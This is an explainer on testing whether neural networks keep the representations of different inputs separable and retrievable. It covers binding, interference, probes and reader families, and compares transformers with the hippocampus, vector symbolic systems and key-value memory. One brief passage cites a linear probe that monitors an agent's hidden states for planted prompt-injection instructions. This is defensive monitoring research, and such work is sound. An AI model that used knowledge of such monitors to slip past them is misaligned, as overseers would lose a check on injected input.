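# How to test whether a neural network keeps its representations of different inputs separate and retrievable

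## What separable and retrievable mean

A neural network turns each input into lists of numbers and computes its output from them. If two inputs that need different outputs produce the same list, the network can't treat them differently. A network can also hold the right information in its lists but fail to retrieve it when computing an output. Both faults look alike from the outside because the network confuses things it should keep apart. Inputs are *separable* if a stated kind of reader can tell their lists of numbers apart. Stored content is *retrievable* if a suitable cue recovers it.

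### How a text becomes vectors

A network consists of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights set during training, and passes a new list to the next layer. The numbers in the new list are the layer's *activations*. The list is a vector, which you can picture as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) explain in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that, through training, directions in this space come to stand for properties of the input, such as furriness, so the vectors for different cats are close together. The *representation* of an input is the vector the network computes for it at a given layer and position.

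A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a separate vector at each position. *Attention* moves information between these vectors. At each token, the network scores tokens for relevance, then adds a mix of the information they hold, weighted by the scores, to the current vector. In most language models, attention uses only the current and earlier tokens, so in "Ann loves pie", the vector at "pie" can contain information about Ann, but the vector at "Ann" contains nothing about pie.

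Only the final position has access to the whole text, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out. The vector at that position is the *last-token state*. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) focuses on this state because the model predicts the next token from it alone. Earlier positions affect the prediction only through this state.

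### Pete, Ann, jam and pie

In an example from *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025), a model receives the statement "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and then the question "Who loves pie?" The right answer is Ann, but it becomes Pete if the two foods in the statement are swapped.

To answer both versions correctly, the model needs *binding*, a record of which items belong together, and *retrieval*, which recovers a stored item from a cue (here, "pie"). As Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe earlier work, the model gathers information about a pair at the pair's last word. The vector at the first "pie" therefore holds information about Ann, which attention can retrieve when the model reads the question. This process can fail in four ways.

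The two texts may get the same representation. Suppose a program represents a text by averaging the vectors of its words. The original and the swapped text contain the same words, so their averages are identical. *Iterated Integrals as Lexical Fingerprints* (2026) notes that this is true for any reordering. A *collision* occurs when two different inputs have the same representation, exactly or within a stated tolerance. If the collision is exact, no later step that receives only the representation can determine which input produced it.

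Representations can also differ in a way that no simple reader can detect. A reader is any procedure that takes a representation and returns an answer. Suppose the network encodes who has the pie in two numbers, each either +1 or −1. The signs match when Ann has the pie and differ when Pete has it. A reader that multiplies the two numbers is right every time. A linear reader can only weight the numbers, add them up and compare the total with a threshold, so it gets at least one of the four combinations wrong whatever weights it uses.

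A representation can also keep every word recoverable but lose the pairing. For example, it might hold the words Pete, Ann, jam and pie, plus a mark for whichever food came last. A reader can tell "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" from the swapped text, "Pete loves pie, Ann loves jam", because they end in different foods. But "Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam" states the same facts as the original and ends in "jam", so the reader classifies it as the swapped text. The reader is relying on word order because the representation doesn't record who loves what.

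Finally, the model may retrieve the wrong pair even when the pairings are intact. For example, the vector at "pie" may point to Ann while attention at the end of the question lands on Pete's clause. The usual cause is *interference*, the corruption of one item's storage or retrieval by other, usually similar, items. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models locate a pair partly by its place in the list. In lists of 20 groups, this worked well at both ends and poorly in the middle, where the signal spread over neighbouring groups. Interference can also affect storage. Beckmann and Queloz describe how networks represent more properties than they have dimensions by letting directions overlap slightly, so activating one property faintly activates others.

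Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025) argue in *Key-value memory in the brain* that the main limit on human memory is retrieving what is stored. They model memory with one vector for finding an item and another for its content.

### Four questions

Each of these failures corresponds to a question that a test can put to a network. The questions run from weak to strong.

1. **Are the representations different?** For two inputs, the distance between their representations has to exceed a stated tolerance. For a whole test set, the figure to report is the *margin*, the smallest distance between any two different inputs in it.
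2. **Can a stated reader tell them apart?** The tester names the kind of reader in advance, for example all linear ones, and checks whether some reader of that kind distinguishes the original text from the swapped one.
3. **Can the content be recovered?** Given the representation of a text that played no part in building the reader, and the cue "pie", the reader has to return "Ann". Reversed clauses and new names must not throw it off.
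4. **Does the model itself use the difference?** The model's own answer has to depend on it. One way to check is an interchange intervention: copy an activation from the run on the swapped text into the run on the original, and see whether the answer changes from Ann to Pete.

### Why one yes does not give the next

Language models almost always represent different prompts differently. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that a standard model with randomly drawn starting weights, trained by gradient descent, gives any two different prompts different last-token states with probability one. They also compared about five billion pairs of real prompts and found no collisions.

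However, the theorem sets no minimum distance between representations. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, proved that the last-token states of certain different sequences become arbitrarily close as the sequences grow longer. The two results are compatible because the theorem is about exact equality between real numbers. But computers round numbers, so the difference disappears once it is smaller than the rounding step. According to *TIDE* (2026), swapping one word for another in a sentence can, for certain word pairs, leave the representations nearly the same through most layers of a small Llama model, with the two versions separating only in the last few.

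Even a comfortable distance may be useless to a given reader. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate this with intercepted messages in cipher. By Shannon's classical measure, the messages carry a great deal of information about the opponent's plans, since unlimited computation would decrypt them. An eavesdropper without that computation learns next to nothing. Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a family $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted readers:

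$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

Here $X$ is the representation and $Y$ is the fact to predict. The first term on the right is the lowest average log loss (a penalty for giving the true value of $Y$ a low probability) that any reader in the family can reach without $X$ as input, and the second is the lowest with $X$ as input.

In the two-number code above, with all four sign combinations equally likely, Shannon's measure gives one full bit of information about who has the pie. If $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of linear readers that output a probability, the one with the lowest log loss always outputs 50–50, so both terms equal one bit and the usable information is zero. If the readers can also multiply the two numbers, the usable information rises to one bit. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*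 (2026) makes the same point about any strongly nonlinear encoding. A reader's failure is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing, and for last-token states Nikolaou and colleagues rule out that explanation.

Recovery scores can also overstate how much content a representation keeps. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, studied CLIP, a model that places matching images and captions close together in a shared space. As a control, they trained encoders to register which attributes a scene contains without tying them to objects. A linear reader still identified a particular object's attribute correctly 66% of the time from images and 85% from texts. A reader given only the two attributes present, and not their pairing, would get at least half right by guessing between them. The right comparison for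 these scores is that *floor*, the score reachable without the ability under test, rather than the 12% or so expected from blind guessing among eight attributes. This comparison removes much of the apparent evidence that the encoders bind attributes to objects.

The ordinary CLIP model shows that information can be recoverable from a model's representations even when the model barely uses it. On synthetic scenes of coloured shapes, Koishigarina and colleagues trained a linear reader to name the colour of a given object from CLIP's image or caption vector. The reader was correct for 96% of images and essentially all captions, including colour-object pairings absent from its training. CLIP itself matches images to captions by comparing the two vectors, and this comparison made almost no use of the pairings. It picked the correct caption over one with the colours swapped 56% of the time, where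 chance is 50%.

Language models can also store a pairing but fail to retrieve it. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, gave 16 models lists of eight pairs, a stretch of random tokens and a question about one pair. They looked only at the trials a model got wrong, and tried to read the right answer from the model's internal state with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to do this. Averaged over the 14 models with enough errors to measure, the probe was right about 32% of the time, against a floor of 12.5%. When they changed only the item in the question, the probe's output generally changed to match, so it was detecting more than which words were present. The result supports this kind of retrieval failure as real, though only for a minority of errors. In the other two thirds, the probe was also wrong, and the pairing may have been lost or stored in a form the probe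 could not read.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap between separable and retrievable information as a ratio. It divides the information that the model's answer carries about the right value by the information that its final state carries about that value. The ratio was low on trials where one small model picked a wrong candidate, because a probe of the final state found the right one 74% of the time, against about 2% by chance.

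A low ratio does not show where the fault lies. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) constructs a case that shows why. In terms of the example, suppose the model's score for "Pete" is always 0, and its score for "Ann" is −1 when Ann is right and −2 when Pete is. The model picks the higher score, so it always answers "Pete". Its answer carries no information, and the ratio is zero. But the right answer can always be read from the score for "Ann", so the information reached the output scores and the error lies entirely in the final comparison.

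The ordering of the questions has one exception, because a difference that the model uses must exist, but a simple reader may still miss it. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) concerns function vectors, which push a model towards performing a task when added to its activations. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites Nadaf's finding that in 5 of 72 combinations of task and model, such vectors changed the output although three kinds of reader all failed to decode the answer. The exception is uncommon in that sample, but it means a failed probe cannot show that a model ignores something.

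### Who needs the answers

These distinctions matter whenever an auditor draws a conclusion from probing a model's activations. If the probe finds a piece of information, that shows the information is available. *What do your logits know?* (2026) separates availability from causal use, and an auditor who wants to explain the model's behaviour needs evidence of causal use. An auditor who reports that the model lacks the information needs to show that a stronger probe would also fail to find it.

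A probe used as a monitor only has to separate the two kinds of input on the traffic it will face, whether or not the model acts on the difference. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) describes a linear probe that tests for signs of planted instructions in a model's input before the model produces its first token.

A model that keeps track of many similar records has to use the right one when it answers, and good performance on short inputs is a poor guide to whether it will. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by repeatedly reassigning a variable, as if Ann moved from pie to tea to ale, and asking for its current value. Of 333 wrong answers from one 7-billion-parameter model, 331 were earlier values of the same variable. The paper also tested two much stronger models, both since superseded, on warehouse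 and software-release logs of 2,048 operations. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 9 of 40 questions about the current state, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, though nine of Opus's misses occurred because it ran out of output space. Both models answered all 40 correctly when given a snapshot of the final state instead of the log.

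## Memory systems with a dedicated binding stage, and how neural networks differ

Some memory systems have an identifiable part that binds items together. Examples are the hippocampus (as neuroscientists usually describe it), vector symbolic systems and key-value memory. A tester can examine the binding part on its own, work out how much it can hold and predict when it will fail. Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, also bind items, but they have no part dedicated to binding.

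### The hippocampus

Mammals need a brain structure called the hippocampus to remember events, such as seeing a particular object in a particular place. On the standard account, a region called the dentate gyrus performs *pattern separation*, which turns similar inputs into less similar internal codes. A region called CA3 then binds the parts of an event. Later, CA3 performs *pattern completion*, which recovers a whole stored pattern from part of it. *The mechanisms for pattern completion and pattern separation in the hippocampus* (Rolls, 2013) describes the circuit in detail, with cell counts from the rat.

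Signals from many areas of the cortex pass through the entorhinal cortex and reach about a million granule cells in the dentate gyrus. These cells compete, so only a few fire for any one input. A simplified model shows why this separates similar inputs. Suppose two inputs each switch on 10 fibres and share 8 of them, an overlap of 80%. Suppose also that every possible set of five fibres has its own granule cell, which fires only when all five are on. Each input then activates 252 cells, 56 of which respond to both inputs, so the overlap drops to 22%.

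CA3 in the rat has about 300,000 cells. Each has only about 46 connections from granule cells but about 12,000 from other CA3 cells. During an event, such as seeing an object in a place, the granule cells determine which CA3 cells fire. The connection between two CA3 cells then strengthens in proportion to the product of their firing rates. This is the binding step, because the cells for the object and the cells for the place now excite each other. When the animal returns to the place, the cells for the place reactivate the cells for the object. Seeing the object again likewise reactivates the cells for the place.

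Storage and recall use different routes into CA3. According to *Hippocampal Discoveries*, the storage route has only 46 connections per cell, too few to recall more than a few memories, so the recall cue arrives through roughly 3,600 direct connections from the entorhinal cortex. Damage to the direct route could therefore leave a memory stored but irretrievable.

The account also gives an estimate of capacity. Rolls puts the largest number of patterns that CA3 can store and retrieve at approximately

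$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{\gamma\, C}{a \ln(1/a)}$$

Here $C$ is the number of modifiable connections each CA3 cell receives from other CA3 cells, the sparseness $a$ is roughly the fraction of cells active in one pattern, and $\gamma$ is a factor of about 0.2 to 0.3. With $C = 12{,}000$ and $a = 0.02$, the estimate is about 36,000 patterns. With $a = 0.1$ and the same $C$ and $\gamma$, it falls to about 12,000. *Memory Storage Fidelity in the Hippocampal Circuit* points out that all such analyses assume the stored patterns are uncorrelated, so the estimate presupposes successful separation.

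Experiments on rodents support both halves of the account, separation and completion. In *Pattern separation of spiketrains in hippocampal neurons*, Madar, Ewell and Jones (2019) stimulated the inputs to the dentate gyrus in slices of mouse brain while recording from its cells. The granule cells' outputs were less alike than their inputs, and CA3 amplified the effect. *Memory, modelling and Marr* describes a study of mice whose CA3 cells lacked a receptor needed for strengthening connections. These mice had trouble finding a hidden platform in a water maze only when most of the surrounding landmarks were missing, which fits the account because recalling a location from few landmarks requires completion.

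The division of labour is less certain than these results suggest. *Memory Storage Fidelity in the Hippocampal Circuit* presents a model in which recall still worked at low to moderate noise after the connections among CA3 cells were removed. The pathway out of CA3, through a region called CA1, could reconstruct the memory without them.

Whether a stage separates patterns also depends on how the tester measures similarity. Wang, Trappenberg and colleagues (2024), in *An Information-Geometric Formulation of Pattern Separation and Evaluation of Existing Indices*, write the usual definition as follows, for two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, a stage $f$ and a distance measure $d$:

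$$d(x_1, x_2) < d\big(f(x_1), f(x_2)\big)$$

Different choices of $d$ can lead to different conclusions from the same recordings. Some common measures also give a high score to a stage that only loses information. For example, adding random noise to two codes makes them less alike, but it also makes it harder to tell which input produced each one. A test of separation therefore has to check both that the codes have moved apart and that the inputs can still be identified from them.

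### Vector symbolic systems

Vector symbolic systems represent structured facts as vectors and use fixed mathematical operations to bind and unbind their parts. Paul Smolensky's tensor products, from 1990, are the most direct version. To bind a food to a person, the system multiplies every number in the food's vector by every number in the person's vector and arranges the products in a grid. To store several pairs, it adds their grids together.

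Take "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" again. Let the food vectors be jam = (1, 0) and pie = (0, 1), and the person vectors Pete = (1, 0) and Ann = (0, 1). The original statement and the version with the foods swapped give

$$T = \text{jam}^{\top}\,\text{Pete} + \text{pie}^{\top}\,\text{Ann} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad T_{\text{swapped}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

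The rows stand for jam and pie, and the columns for Pete and Ann. To unbind, the system multiplies the cue by the grid, so pie times $T$ gives (0, 1), which is Ann. With $T_{\text{swapped}}$, the same cue gives (1, 0), which is Pete. Averaging word vectors gives the two statements the same vector, but the tensor product gives them different grids. It also gives "Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam" the same grid as the original, as it should, because the order of addition makes no difference.

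The drawback is size. Binding two vectors of 1,000 numbers produces a grid of a million, and binding that grid to a third vector produces a billion. Tony Plate's holographic reduced representations, developed in the 1990s, avoid this growth by using *circular convolution*, which adds up the products in the grid so that the result is only as long as the original vectors:

$$(x \circledast y)_i = \sum_j x_j\, y_{i-j}$$

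The index $i-j$ wraps around, so the position before the first is the last. To unbind, the system convolves the stored vector with a rearranged copy of the cue, in which the first number stays first and the rest are reversed.

For example, let jam = (1, 0, 0, 0), pie = (0, 1, 0, 0), Pete = (1, 1, −1, −1) and Ann = (1, −1, 1, −1). Convolving a vector with jam leaves it unchanged, while convolving it with pie moves every number one place to the right, with the last number wrapping round to the front.

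- **Bind.** Pete with jam is (1, 1, −1, −1). Ann with pie is (−1, 1, −1, 1).
- **Store.** The sum of the two is (0, 2, −2, 0).
- **Unbind with pie.** Moving every number one place back to the left gives (2, −2, 0, 0).
- **Clean up.** This vector is neither name, so the system compares it with each name it knows by multiplying matching entries and adding. The score is 4 for Ann and 0 for Pete, so the answer is Ann.

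Practical systems use random vectors, so the clean-up step must also remove noise. With unit-length random vectors of 1,000 numbers and two stored pairs, the right name scores about 1, and a wrong name typically scores within about 0.05 of zero. With 100 pairs, wrong names typically score about 0.3 above or below zero, so a search through a long list of names will sometimes pick a wrong one. Reliable retrieval therefore depends on the number of dimensions, stored pairs and candidates in the clean-up list.

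Other systems bind strings of bits with XOR, which outputs 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. Applying XOR with the same cue a second time restores the original exactly. Chuma, Otsuka and Sato (2026) describe a memory that combines XOR with shifts in *Bridging Silicon and the Hippocampus*, and they speculate that the dentate gyrus and CA3 perform similar arithmetic. They acknowledge that biological noise would make the reversal only approximate.

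### Key-value memory

A key-value memory stores each item as two vectors. The *key* is the vector the system finds the item by, and the *value* holds the item's content. To look something up, the system compares a third vector, the *query*, with the keys. In the simplest version, which Gershman and colleagues trace to a 1972 model by Teuvo Kohonen, the memory is a single matrix. Writing an item means adding the product of its key and value, and reading means multiplying the query by the matrix:

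$$M = \sum_n k_n^{\top} v_n, \qquad qM = \sum_n (q \cdot k_n)\, v_n$$

The matrix is a sum of tensor products, each with a food as key and a person as value. In the second equation, a query returns the sum of all the stored values, each weighted by how well its key matches the query.

This blending causes interference. Suppose the memory holds two items whose keys have length 1 and a cosine of 0.3. (The cosine measures how closely two vectors' directions agree, and for unit vectors it equals their dot product.) Querying with the first key gives

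$$k_1 M = (k_1 \cdot k_1)\, v_1 + (k_1 \cdot k_2)\, v_2 = v_1 + 0.3\, v_2$$

The first value comes back with 30% of the second added to it. The error is zero only if the keys are orthogonal, and a space of $D$ dimensions holds at most $D$ mutually orthogonal keys. Errors also add up across items. With ten other items whose keys all have a cosine of 0.3 with the query, the unwanted values have a total weight of 3, against 1 for the right one. The delta rule, another way of writing to the matrix, reduces such errors by subtracting what the memory already returns for a key from the new value before writing it.

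Another remedy is to keep the keys and values as separate lists and sharpen the weights before blending. A *softmax* does this by raising the constant $e$ to the power of each similarity and dividing by the total, so the weights sum to 1. If the system first multiplies the similarities by 10, the two in the example become 10 and 3, and the second item's weight is

$$\frac{e^{3}}{e^{10} + e^{3}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{7}} \approx 0.001$$

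The interference falls from 0.3 to about 0.001. The same calculation gives a guarantee for a whole memory. If all $N$ keys have length 1, no two have a cosine above $c$, and the query equals the right key, then the right item's weight is at least

$$\frac{1}{1 + (N-1)\,e^{-10(1-c)}}$$

With a thousand competitors at a cosine of 0.3, the right item keeps only 52% of the weight, because the competitors' small weights add up. With a single competitor at a cosine of 0.9, it keeps 73%. The softmax therefore separates the right item well from a few dissimilar competitors, but much less well from many of them or from a near-duplicate.

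A larger multiplier would sharpen the weights further. At the extreme, the memory would return only the value whose key best matches the query. Gershman and colleagues note that this is ideal without noise but fragile when there is noise. If noise in the query makes a wrong key match even slightly better than the right one, the memory returns an entirely wrong value.

A better solution is to choose keys that are far apart, which a system can do without distorting the content if it keeps keys and values separate. Suppose a shop records that Ann ordered pie in March and again in April. The two values should be nearly identical, but the keys need to differ so that a question about April finds the April record. If a single vector served as both key and value, moving the records apart would distort their content. More generally, Gershman and colleagues point out that a system can optimise its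 keys for discriminability (how easily a query can tell them apart) and its values for fidelity (how accurately they preserve content).

They illustrate this with a toy memory that has to output one of two target vectors, (0, 1) or (1, 0), when given a key. The keys and values start at random positions in a two-dimensional space and move during training. The two classes of keys end up in opposite quadrants, where a softmax can easily separate them. The values move towards the target vectors.

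A designer can also fix the keys in advance. Gershman and colleagues describe two models of the hippocampal system, MESH and Vector-HaSH, that attach content to a large set of well-separated keys. Both models match a noisy query to the nearest key, then retrieve the content attached to it. Their performance declines gradually as the memory fills up, whereas many models that learn their keys or use the same vectors as keys and values fail abruptly past a threshold.

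### What a transformer has instead

A transformer has keys, values and queries too. In each layer, several *attention heads* work in parallel. Each head multiplies the vector $x$ at a position by three learned matrices to get a key $xW_k$, a value $xW_v$ and a query $xW_q$. The head compares the query with the keys to get relevance scores, which a softmax turns into weights for averaging the values. A feed-forward network then processes each position separately and adds its result.

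To answer "Who loves pie?", the network must use one head to copy information about Ann to the first "pie", where later layers compute new keys and values. At the end of the question, another head must compute a query that matches the key at that "pie", and the value there must encode Ann's name in a form the remaining layers can turn into an answer.

Binding depends on the copying step, separation on the keys it produces, and retrieval on the query. None of these functions is built into a particular head or layer. Training adjusts the weights to improve next-word prediction, and any separation and binding develop as a by-product. Researchers have found partial structure, such as learned tags called binding IDs that link related items in some models, but the same layers also handle grammar, factual knowledge and everything else the model does.

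These functions share the same vectors as well as the same layers. The overlapping directions that let a network fit in extra features are known as *superposition*. The smallest example has three features in two dimensions, with their directions spaced evenly round a circle:

$$f_1 = (1,\ 0), \quad f_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \quad f_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

To read a feature, the network takes the dot product of the current vector with that feature's direction and treats negative results as zero. The outcome depends on how many features are active:

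| Active features | Vector | Reading for $f_1$ | Reading for $f_2$ | Reading for $f_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ only | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5, treated as 0 | −0.5, treated as 0 |
| $f_1$ and $f_2$ | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1, treated as 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one of the three features is active, it reads perfectly. When two are active, each reads at half strength, but the network can still identify which two are active. When all three are active, they cancel out, and the result is identical to having no active features. Testing the features only one or two at a time would miss this exact collision.

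Large networks have room for more nearly orthogonal feature directions. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude, so a single active feature barely changes the readings of the others. But if 100 random features are active at full strength, together they typically change any one reading by about 0.16. Interference between keys adds up in the same way.

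The table below compares the four systems. Its column for the hippocampus follows the standard account.

| | Hippocampus | Vector symbolic system | Key-value memory | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Place of separation** | Dentate gyrus | Choice of dissimilar vectors, plus clean-up | Keys, plus the softmax if there is one | Learned, over many layers |
| **Place of binding** | Connections among CA3 cells | A fixed operation, such as convolution | The pairing of each key with its value | Learned, over many layers |
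| **Stored contents** | Connection strengths | A sum of bound pairs | A matrix, or lists of keys and values | Keys and values for the current text; weights from training |
| **Limits on capacity** | Connections per cell and sparseness | Dimensions, number of pairs and number of candidates | Number of items and overlap between keys | Overlap between keys and between features, both of which vary with the text |
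| **Open to inspection** | A small sample of cells | Every vector and operation | Every key, value and weight | Every activation and weight, but without labels for their functions |

### How far the contrast holds

The contrast between systems with a binding stage and neural networks without one may not be sharp, because attention is itself a key-value memory and the human hippocampus may not follow the standard account.

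Gershman and colleagues show that attention is a special case of the key-value memory described above. It uses a softmax and divides the similarities by the square root of the vectors' dimension, whereas the earlier example multiplied them by 10. They also review a theorem showing that any linear layer trained by gradient descent is equivalent to a key-value memory whose keys are the inputs it received in training and whose values are the error signals that adjusted its weights. A transformer therefore contains many key-value memories.

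A narrower difference remains between attention and a stand-alone key-value memory. Whoever builds the memory decides what counts as an item to store. An attention head computes its keys and values from vectors that earlier layers have already mixed, so its contents depend on all the preceding computation. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads performs 1,024 such lookups at every position, and nobody specifies which of them should retrieve Ann.

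Researchers disagree about whether cells in the human hippocampus encode specific combinations, such as one person in one setting. Quian Quiroga (2020), in *No Pattern Separation in the Human Hippocampus*, argued that they do not. Recordings from individual human neurons suggested to him that a cell that responds to a particular person does so in any context, and that memories consist of such cells firing together in partly overlapping groups. He proposed that this lack of pattern separation might help explain why people generalise so well.

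Rolls (2021), in *On pattern separation in the primate, including human, hippocampus*, replied that these recordings could not settle the question because a proper test would need recordings from the dentate gyrus, where the separation supposedly happens, and memories that form in a single trial. In one key experiment, people often took about six trials to learn the associations. Rolls also argued that cells should respond to more than one part of an event after learning, because CA3 recalls the whole event from any part. That is a fair reading of the theory, but it makes the theory hard to refute with recordings made after learning.

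Later recordings, all from patients with electrodes implanted for medical reasons, partly support each side. In *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* (Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues, 2025), patients learned two different stories about each of two people or places. Of 33 units in the hippocampus and amygdala that responded to a particular person or place, only one responded differently to the two stories. A decoder using all the units from a session identified the person or place 84% of the time but the story only 46% of the time (chance was 50% for both). But the patients learned to recall the stories, so their brains must have recorded the difference somewhere. The sessions averaged only about 35 units each, and a sample that small could easily miss a code that uses very few cells.

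Urgolites, Wixted and colleagues (2022), in *Two kinds of memory signals in neurons of the human hippocampus*, had looked for such a code. Their patients saw a long series of words, each of which appeared twice, and judged whether each was new or repeated. In the hippocampus, but not in three other regions, repeated words produced more extreme responses than new ones. The difference came from only about 0.25% of the recordings, and the cells responsible reacted strongly to an average of 1.66 repeated words each. That number is low partly because the analysis selected the most extreme responses. The comparison between new and repeated words is better evidence, because a cell that simply responded to a word's meaning would have fired both times the word appeared.

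*Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context* (Bausch, Niediek and colleagues, 2026) suggests how binding could work without many neurons that respond to specific combinations. Patients read a question, such as "Bigger?", and then compared two pictures. Of 3,109 neurons recorded in and around the hippocampus, 597 responded to particular pictures and 200 to particular questions, with little overlap between the groups. Only 50 responded to a specific combination of picture and question, though chance alone would produce about 3. After the task had paired pictures with questions, the firing of picture neurons in the entorhinal cortex predicted the firing of question neurons in the hippocampus tens of milliseconds later.

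If the pairing lies in the relative timing of the cells' firing, examining the cells one at a time will miss it. Standard measures of pattern separation may miss it too. Wang and colleagues simulated two neurons and changed only how often they fired together, keeping each neuron's firing rate the same. None of the measures they evaluated adequately captured the change.

*Cellular code for mnemonic pattern separation in the human hippocampus* (Kurilenko, Mosher and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for separation in people, based on recordings of 3,506 neurons in 97 patients. The patients saw new images that resembled earlier ones and sometimes falsely remembered having seen them. Even then, some cells responded differently to these images than to ones the patients had seen before. Activity in the hippocampus predicted whether an image was old or new, while activity in a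 frontal region involved in preparing actions predicted what the patient would decide. The hippocampus could therefore hold the correct distinction while the patient gave the wrong answer, much as a probe can find the right answer inside a language model that outputs a wrong one.

The recordings make it unlikely that people lack pattern separation entirely, but they also show that cells for specific combinations are rare. Separation may also happen at more than one stage. *Extra-hippocampal contributions to pattern separation* reviews evidence that brain regions involved in control may promote it, both in sensory areas that feed the hippocampus and in the hippocampus itself. The human brain may therefore be closer to a transformer in this respect than the standard account implies. Both differ clearly from engineered memories, where the designer decides which part does the binding.

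### What this means for testing

In an engineered key-value memory, a tester can collect all the keys, find the largest cosine between any two, and calculate the smallest weight the right item can receive. This minimum holds for every lookup that uses an exact key, whatever the values contain. The tester must still do two separate, well-defined checks to confirm that the right values were stored and that queries contain little noise.

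No such calculation can guarantee that a transformer will retrieve correctly, because its keys depend on the text. Keys that are far enough apart for one text may be too close together for another. A head can also attend to the correct position and still return the wrong content. In the pie example, attention at the end of the question may land on the correct position, but the answer will be wrong if an earlier layer copied Pete's name there instead of Ann's. Conversely, one head may confuse the two clauses without affecting the answer, because another head supplies the right name.

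Even if a tester could check every part separately, the whole might still be unreliable. If an answer needs 20 lookups in a row, and each succeeds 99% of the time with independent errors, all 20 succeed only 82% of the time. Chuma and colleagues account for this in their memory system by multiplying the confidence of each step to score a chain of lookups. In a transformer, the steps also share vectors, so their errors may not be independent, and superposition can corrupt a feature that looked fine when the tester activated it alone.

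A tester therefore has to trace the information through the whole network by comparing representations at several layers, using inputs that combine many items, and changing activations to find which differences the model's answer depends on.

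## Deciding what to test and what counts as a pass

Before measuring anything, a tester has to choose the inputs, where in the network to look, the reader and the disturbances. Testing a model with 32 layers, using three readers on four kinds of input, gives 384 combinations. A tester who picks among them after seeing the results can nearly always find one that passes. The international standard for testing fingerprint and face recognition systems, which also have to keep many similar records apart, requires testers to decide in advance which factors to vary, hold fixed, randomise or ignore (ISO/IEC, 2021).

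### Which inputs

Random pairs of texts are easy to collect and resemble ordinary inputs, but they are mainly useful for catching gross faults. Two random texts usually differ in topic, length and vocabulary, so even a crude representation separates them. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, removed the length difference by cutting the texts to the same number of tokens, but differences in topic and vocabulary usually remain.

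Nearest neighbours make a harder test. The tester computes representations for a large set of inputs and finds the closest other input to each one, which can reveal confusable pairs that nobody would have thought to write. Nikolaou and colleagues went further by taking the ten prompts with the closest last-token states, adding every token in the vocabulary to each, and comparing the results. However, the nearest pairs may be harmless, such as two wordings of the same request, and they change with the layer and the distance measure.

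Minimal pairs differ in a single token, as when "5 mg" becomes "50 mg". If the network confuses them, the tester knows which distinction it lost. Role swaps keep all the words and change who has what, as in the Pete and Ann example. They catch representations that record which words appeared but not how they were paired. Both test only the distinctions that the tester thought of. Role swaps also need a control with the clauses reversed, to rule out the word-order shortcut described earlier.

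A sensible test set consists mostly of minimal pairs and role swaps for the distinctions that matter, plus nearest neighbours to find problems the tester didn't anticipate.

### Where to look, and with which reader

The last-token state is the natural place to check whether the model still has the whole text available when it starts to answer. But the model may store a pairing at an earlier position, as it does at "pie" in the same example.

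Testing every position covers this case, but in a left-to-right model the informative positions are the ones after the changed word. The vectors before it are identical in both texts, so a collision there means nothing. The vectors at the changed word differ simply because the words do, so separation there means very little.

Results also depend on the layer. At full precision, von Strauss found pairs of states within 0.01 of each other only in the early layers. After coarse rounding, such pairs appeared throughout the network, especially in the last third. It is therefore best to measure distances at every layer. A tester who wants a single layer for a trained reader should choose it on separate data, because the best of many layers can score well by luck. If readers at 32 layers have only chance accuracy on 100 yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent, the best of them will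 typically score about 60%.

The right reader depends on the claim:

- **Any decoder.** This suits the claim that the information is still present, for example when the worry is that stored activations could leak a user's text. It is too generous for most other purposes, because a powerful decoder can reconstruct the prompt and work out the answer itself.
- **A linear reader.** This suits the claim that the information is in easy reach of the next layer, since attention heads also start by multiplying vectors by a matrix. It will miss information in a form such as the two-number code described earlier.
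- **The model itself.** Its answers are what users depend on, so any claim about behaviour needs them. A wrong answer doesn't show whether storage or retrieval failed, though, so the other readers remain useful for diagnosis.

### Which disturbances

Representations that are distinct in a run without noise may merge when the network is in use. Von Strauss proved that a set of representations stays distinct if a disturbance moves each one by less than half the margin. A larger disturbance can merge the closest pair. The tester can measure how far the expected noise moves the representations and compare that distance with half the margin.

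Developers often store numbers at lower precision to save memory, so the specification has to state which numbers they round. Von Strauss rounded the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and found no collisions at 8 bits but 1,713 colliding pairs at 4 bits. Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights of several models to 4 bits and found no collisions. These results are compatible because rounding activations to 4 bits leaves each one only about 16 possible values, whereas rounding the weights produces a slightly different network whose activations can still differ by small amounts.

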